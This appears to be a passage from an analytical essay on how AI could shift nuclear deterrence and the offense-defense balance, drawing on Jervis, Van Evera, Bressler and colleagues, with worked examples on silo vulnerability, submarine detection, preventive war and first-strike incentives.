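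Even with a 96 percent chance of destroying each silo, an attacker has less than a 2 percent chance of destroying all 100. Greater accuracy also makes it practical to aim three or more warheads at each silo, because the warheads are less likely to destroy one another. If every warhead's success is independent, a third warhead raises the chance of destroying a given silo to 99.2 percent and the chance of destroying all 100 to about 45 percent. These figures assume the defender does not launch its missiles before the warheads arrive.

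Greater accuracy also reduces the explosive power an attacker needs. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a warhead's yield, so if the typical miss distance falls by half, a warhead with one-eighth of the yield is as effective against a hard target. Press expects that conventional weapons will be able to destroy some of these targets. A government might find it easier to order a disarming strike that killed fewer civilians.

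AI matters most for finding weapons, since better guidance doesn't help against a weapon the attacker can't find. Software can search satellite images for trucks that carry nuclear missiles, or pick out faint submarine noises in sonar recordings. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made what was once a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* puts the danger in the mid-2030s, when AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible.

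The Columbia example is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that AI speeds up only the search for submarines. If AI also speeds up research on quieter propulsion, decoys and jamming, a century of progress in sensing would be accompanied by similar progress in hiding. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the sensors and underwater drones that could threaten missile submarines can also protect them by detecting anything trying to follow them. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, likewise expect new technology to help states deceive attackers, receive warning and communicate with their forces.

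Submarines are also hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Searchers therefore rely on sound, and modern submarines make very little of it in a noisy ocean that covers tens of millions of square miles. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offers a real improvement in detection, and an incremental one. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to currently survivable submarine forces. Noisier submarines, or those that must pass through narrow straits, are less secure. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines as they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, although Winter-Levy says it never came close to being able to destroy the entire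 force.

The defender's strongest protection is that the attacker must find everything at once. Suppose an attacker can track each submarine 90 percent of the time, far better than any navy is known to do. If the defender has five at sea and the attacker's failures are independent, the attacker has only a 59 percent chance of tracking all five at a given moment. A single missed submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

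Truck-mounted launchers are easier to find, but their owners have cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and nets over roads. Driving faster also helps, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached since it was last sighted, and therefore the number of warheads the attacker needs to cover that area.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the country, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. Missile defenses are also vulnerable to saturation, since decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites an American proposal to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

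The case for a new era in which second-strike forces are vulnerable is therefore stronger for silos and small arsenals than for large fleets of quiet submarines. In a letter about Lieber and Press's argument, MIT researchers Carr and MacDonald similarly objected that improvements in many technologies do not prove "a dramatically new era is dawning." The main uncertainty is how quickly AI advances, because most of the countermeasures assume that the defender has time to respond. Lalwani accepts that a very sudden jump in AI could change the conclusion.

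A government may react before any such jump happens. Press argues that even people who doubt AI can find launchers concede that owners will be less confident their launchers are safe. Those owners may build more weapons or keep them ready to fire at short notice. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that losing secure second-strike forces could create dangerous pressure to escalate. Fear of losing them could create some of the same pressure.

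### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis thought that the likelihood of war depends both on how hard conquest is and on whether states can tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. By his account, then, there would not necessarily be fewer wars if AI made conquest harder. He combined the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
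| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. | A security dilemma remains, but rivals can often both feel safe. |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get warning of it. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders believed they lived in it. Jervis thought most periods of history fit the world where defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike. Two nuclear powers that relied only on missile submarines could reach the doubly stable world. Submarine-launched missiles are poor weapons against submarines, so neither side has to respond when the other builds more. To threaten its rival's submarines, a state would have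 to invest in anti-submarine warfare, which the rival could recognize as a hostile step.

Drones do not offer this separation between attack and defense. A drone that stops an assault can also kill the drone crews who protect a defensive line. *Swords and Shields* gives an example in which swarms attack air defenses so that crewed aircraft can follow safely, while autonomy also improves the defenses against such swarms. A settled land front is therefore likely to fit the world that Jervis considered most common. Rivals on such a front can usually both hold their ground, but each still has reason to worry about the other's drone factories.

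Limited mobility makes some weapons more clearly defensive. Sea mines near a state's own coast, buried sensors and interceptors fixed to one site are of little use for taking a neighbor's land. Short range is a less reliable sign that a weapon is defensive. Jervis mentions, for example, that Egypt could attack Israel in 1973 only because anti-aircraft missiles covered its troops.

Software makes the problem worse because an update can give the same machines a new mission overnight. Jervis expected states to get warning of aggression because offensive weapons take time to build, but drones may give very little warning. The equipment that moves and supplies an army is harder to disguise, so a state might get better early warning from counting its neighbor's landing ships, bridging equipment and forward fuel depots than from counting its drones.

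Van Evera argues that easy conquest causes war by tempting aggressors, frightening peaceful states into expanding for safety, speeding up arms races, and making governments more secretive and less willing to negotiate. James Fearon, another political scientist, suggested that easy conquest might instead make states more careful, because losing a war could mean losing everything. Van Evera considers the logic sound but found very few leaders who had reasoned that way.

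### When the middle is worst

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, models how offensive advantage affects two equal states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. Each state has resources of 1 per period and spends *a* on arms. In peace, they divide disputed goods worth *v* equally. The winner of a war gets all the disputed goods, keeps its own resources without further spending on arms, and takes the loser's territory, worth *t* per period. It pays a war cost of *c* per period, and the loser gets nothing. Each state values the next period at *δ* times the present one.

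In the simplest version of the model, attacking a peaceful neighbor pays only if the chance of victory exceeds

[δ(1 − a) + v/2] / [v − c + δ(1 + t)].

With invented values of δ = 0.9, v = 0.2, t = 0.5, c = 0.1 and a = 0.1, the threshold is about 63 percent. If each state has to spend 0.3 on arms instead of 0.1, the threshold drops to about 50 percent. Higher arms spending in peacetime can therefore make war more attractive, because the winner would no longer have to bear that expense.

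If c rises to 0.65, war is not worth fighting even for a state that is certain to win. Bressler and colleagues call this the "Pyrrhic Victory Condition" and give nuclear weapons as a possible cause. In their account, nuclear weapons can prevent war by making the losses too great, separately from any effect on the offense-defense balance. Jervis and Van Evera count the same effect as a defensive advantage. Separating the two effects is more useful for AI, which could make victory easier while nuclear weapons keep the losses too great for victory to be worthwhile.

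In the fuller versions, where states choose their arms spending and wars consist of several operations, the welfare of states follows a U shape as offense gets stronger. States do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. As offense improves, deterrence requires more arms and eventually fails. States do worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long and destructive. When offense is very strong, war is likely but short, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against.

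Arms spending in a war peaks when neither attack nor defense has an advantage, because extra forces then have the most effect on who wins. If the attacker nearly always wins, attacking matters more than having a slightly larger army. Bressler and colleagues illustrate the benefits of decisive conquest with Japan, which three successive leaders unified after more than a century of civil war, and with China, where the state of Qin conquered its rivals in nine years after centuries of war.

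The paper ranks a strong defense above any other outcome and voluntary federation above conquest, and it warns that leaders often overestimate the offense. The model is also limited when several states have AI, because it includes only two states, so one victory ends the need for arms forever. With four states, the winner would still have to arm against the other two, and much of the gain would disappear.

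The model also defines the attacker as the state that strikes first, so its measure of offensive advantage combines the ease of conquest with the advantage of striking first. If AI increased only the advantage of striking first, states could face more pressure to start wars without getting the short, decisive wars that make very high offensive advantage less harmful in the model.

If Van Evera is right that conquest is almost never easier than defense, most real cases lie on the side of the U-shaped curve where a shift toward offense does harm. The model then supports the ordinary view that stronger defenses are better for states. Its main lesson is that even a small shift toward offense may do more than a little damage.

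### The error of 1914

Leaders act on what they believe the balance to be, and they can be badly wrong. In 1914, Germany and France both believed that offense had the advantage. In early August, Germany sent its main armies through Belgium toward northern France, while France attacked in Alsace-Lorraine. The French attack failed almost immediately, and the German one stopped short of Paris.

Van Evera and Jack Snyder, another political scientist, called this belief the "cult of the offensive." Snyder put much of the blame on armies that preferred to attack because offensive plans gave them more independence and prestige. Jervis argued in 1978 that if the governments had understood the power of the defense, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of their enemies' territory. Van Evera concludes that a false belief in easy conquest causes the same dangers as conquest that is actually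 easy, and that perceptions have had even larger effects than reality.

Scott Sagan, another contributor to the reader, disputed this reading of 1914, arguing that the powers also needed offensive plans to protect their allies. France could not help Russia by staying behind its own forts while Germany attacked in the east. Belief in a strong defense did not bring peace in 1939. France and Britain expected a long war of fortifications and did little while the German army was busy in Poland, and Germany used the time to prepare the attack that defeated France.

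AI makes it easy to misjudge the offense-defense balance. Because software is hard to count, a leader may have no good way to check a general's promise of a quick victory, and a one-sided war like Azerbaijan's in 2020 can make the promise sound credible. Bressler and colleagues list six invasions that their planners expected to be swift but that became long wars of attrition, from Japan's attack on Korea in 1592 to Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980. A state could also overestimate defense by generalizing from the war in Ukraine, and leave a quiet border almost empty of troops.

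### War before a rival catches up

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Van Evera argues that easy conquest makes such wars more tempting and surprise attacks more valuable. Suppose one state's forces are worth 1.6 times its rival's today, but the rival has more factories and is catching up in AI, so the ratio will be reversed in five years. If conquest requires a 3:1 advantage, neither state can conquer the other now or then. If it requires 1.5:1, the leading state can conquer its rival today and could itself be conquered in five years. A treaty may not reassure the leading state, since the rival's current government can't guarantee how a future one will use its new strength.

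A rival that only reaches parity is much less of a threat. At 1:1 it still can't conquer the former leader under either ratio, so the leader loses an opportunity but stays safe. Governments may struggle to tell the two situations apart because they can't see where the rival's progress will stop.

Second-strike forces make preventive war between nuclear powers extremely dangerous, however large the gap in AI, but they don't entirely remove the motive. A state that expects its submarines to become detectable in ten years has a reason to act while it can still retaliate, perhaps by sabotaging a rival's research. States without nuclear weapons or a reliable protector are more exposed to open attack. For them, a strong conventional defense is the better safeguard, because it makes both preventive war and later threats less likely to succeed.

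### When machines act fast

Several of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed worry that AI will leave leaders less time to decide. Having less time is most dangerous when striking first brings a large advantage, because two states that both prefer peace would each still rather attack than wait for an attack. Bressler and colleagues find the security dilemma in a game with these preferences.

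In an invented example, peace is worth 100 to each state. A state that strikes first gets 40, a state that is struck while waiting gets 0, and each gets 20 if they strike together. If a state puts the probability that the other is about to attack at q, waiting is worth 100(1 − q) and attacking is worth 40(1 − q) + 20q, so attacking is worth more only if q exceeds 75 percent.

Now suppose that a fast, coordinated first strike could destroy most of the other side's launchers before they fire, so that striking first is worth 90. Attacking then looks better once q exceeds 33 percent. Each government also knows that the other has become quicker to attack, which raises its estimate of q, so fear can lead two states to war even if both want peace.

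Speed also makes false alarms harder to catch. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. He had minutes to decide, and a system that responded within seconds would have left no time for that judgment.

Forces that can survive an attack reduce the pressure to act quickly, because their owner can wait. The British submarine letter is an extreme case, since the crew can spend days confirming that the attack was real. Vulnerable forces increase the pressure. In 1941 the United States sent B-17 bombers to the Philippines to deter Japan, and Japanese aircraft destroyed about half of them on the first day of the war there. Jervis adds that the effect depends on where a weapon is vulnerable. A missile that is easy to destroy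 on its launcher creates a reason to strike first, but one that is easy to shoot down in flight does not.

Drones could be vulnerable to a first strike or able to survive one, depending on how they are stored. Thousands of them in a few warehouses near a border would be an inviting target, but if the same number were scattered in hidden containers, enough could survive to stop the invasion that followed. A state with dispersed forces could let machines shoot down incoming missiles within seconds while leaving people hours or days to decide whether to attack another country.
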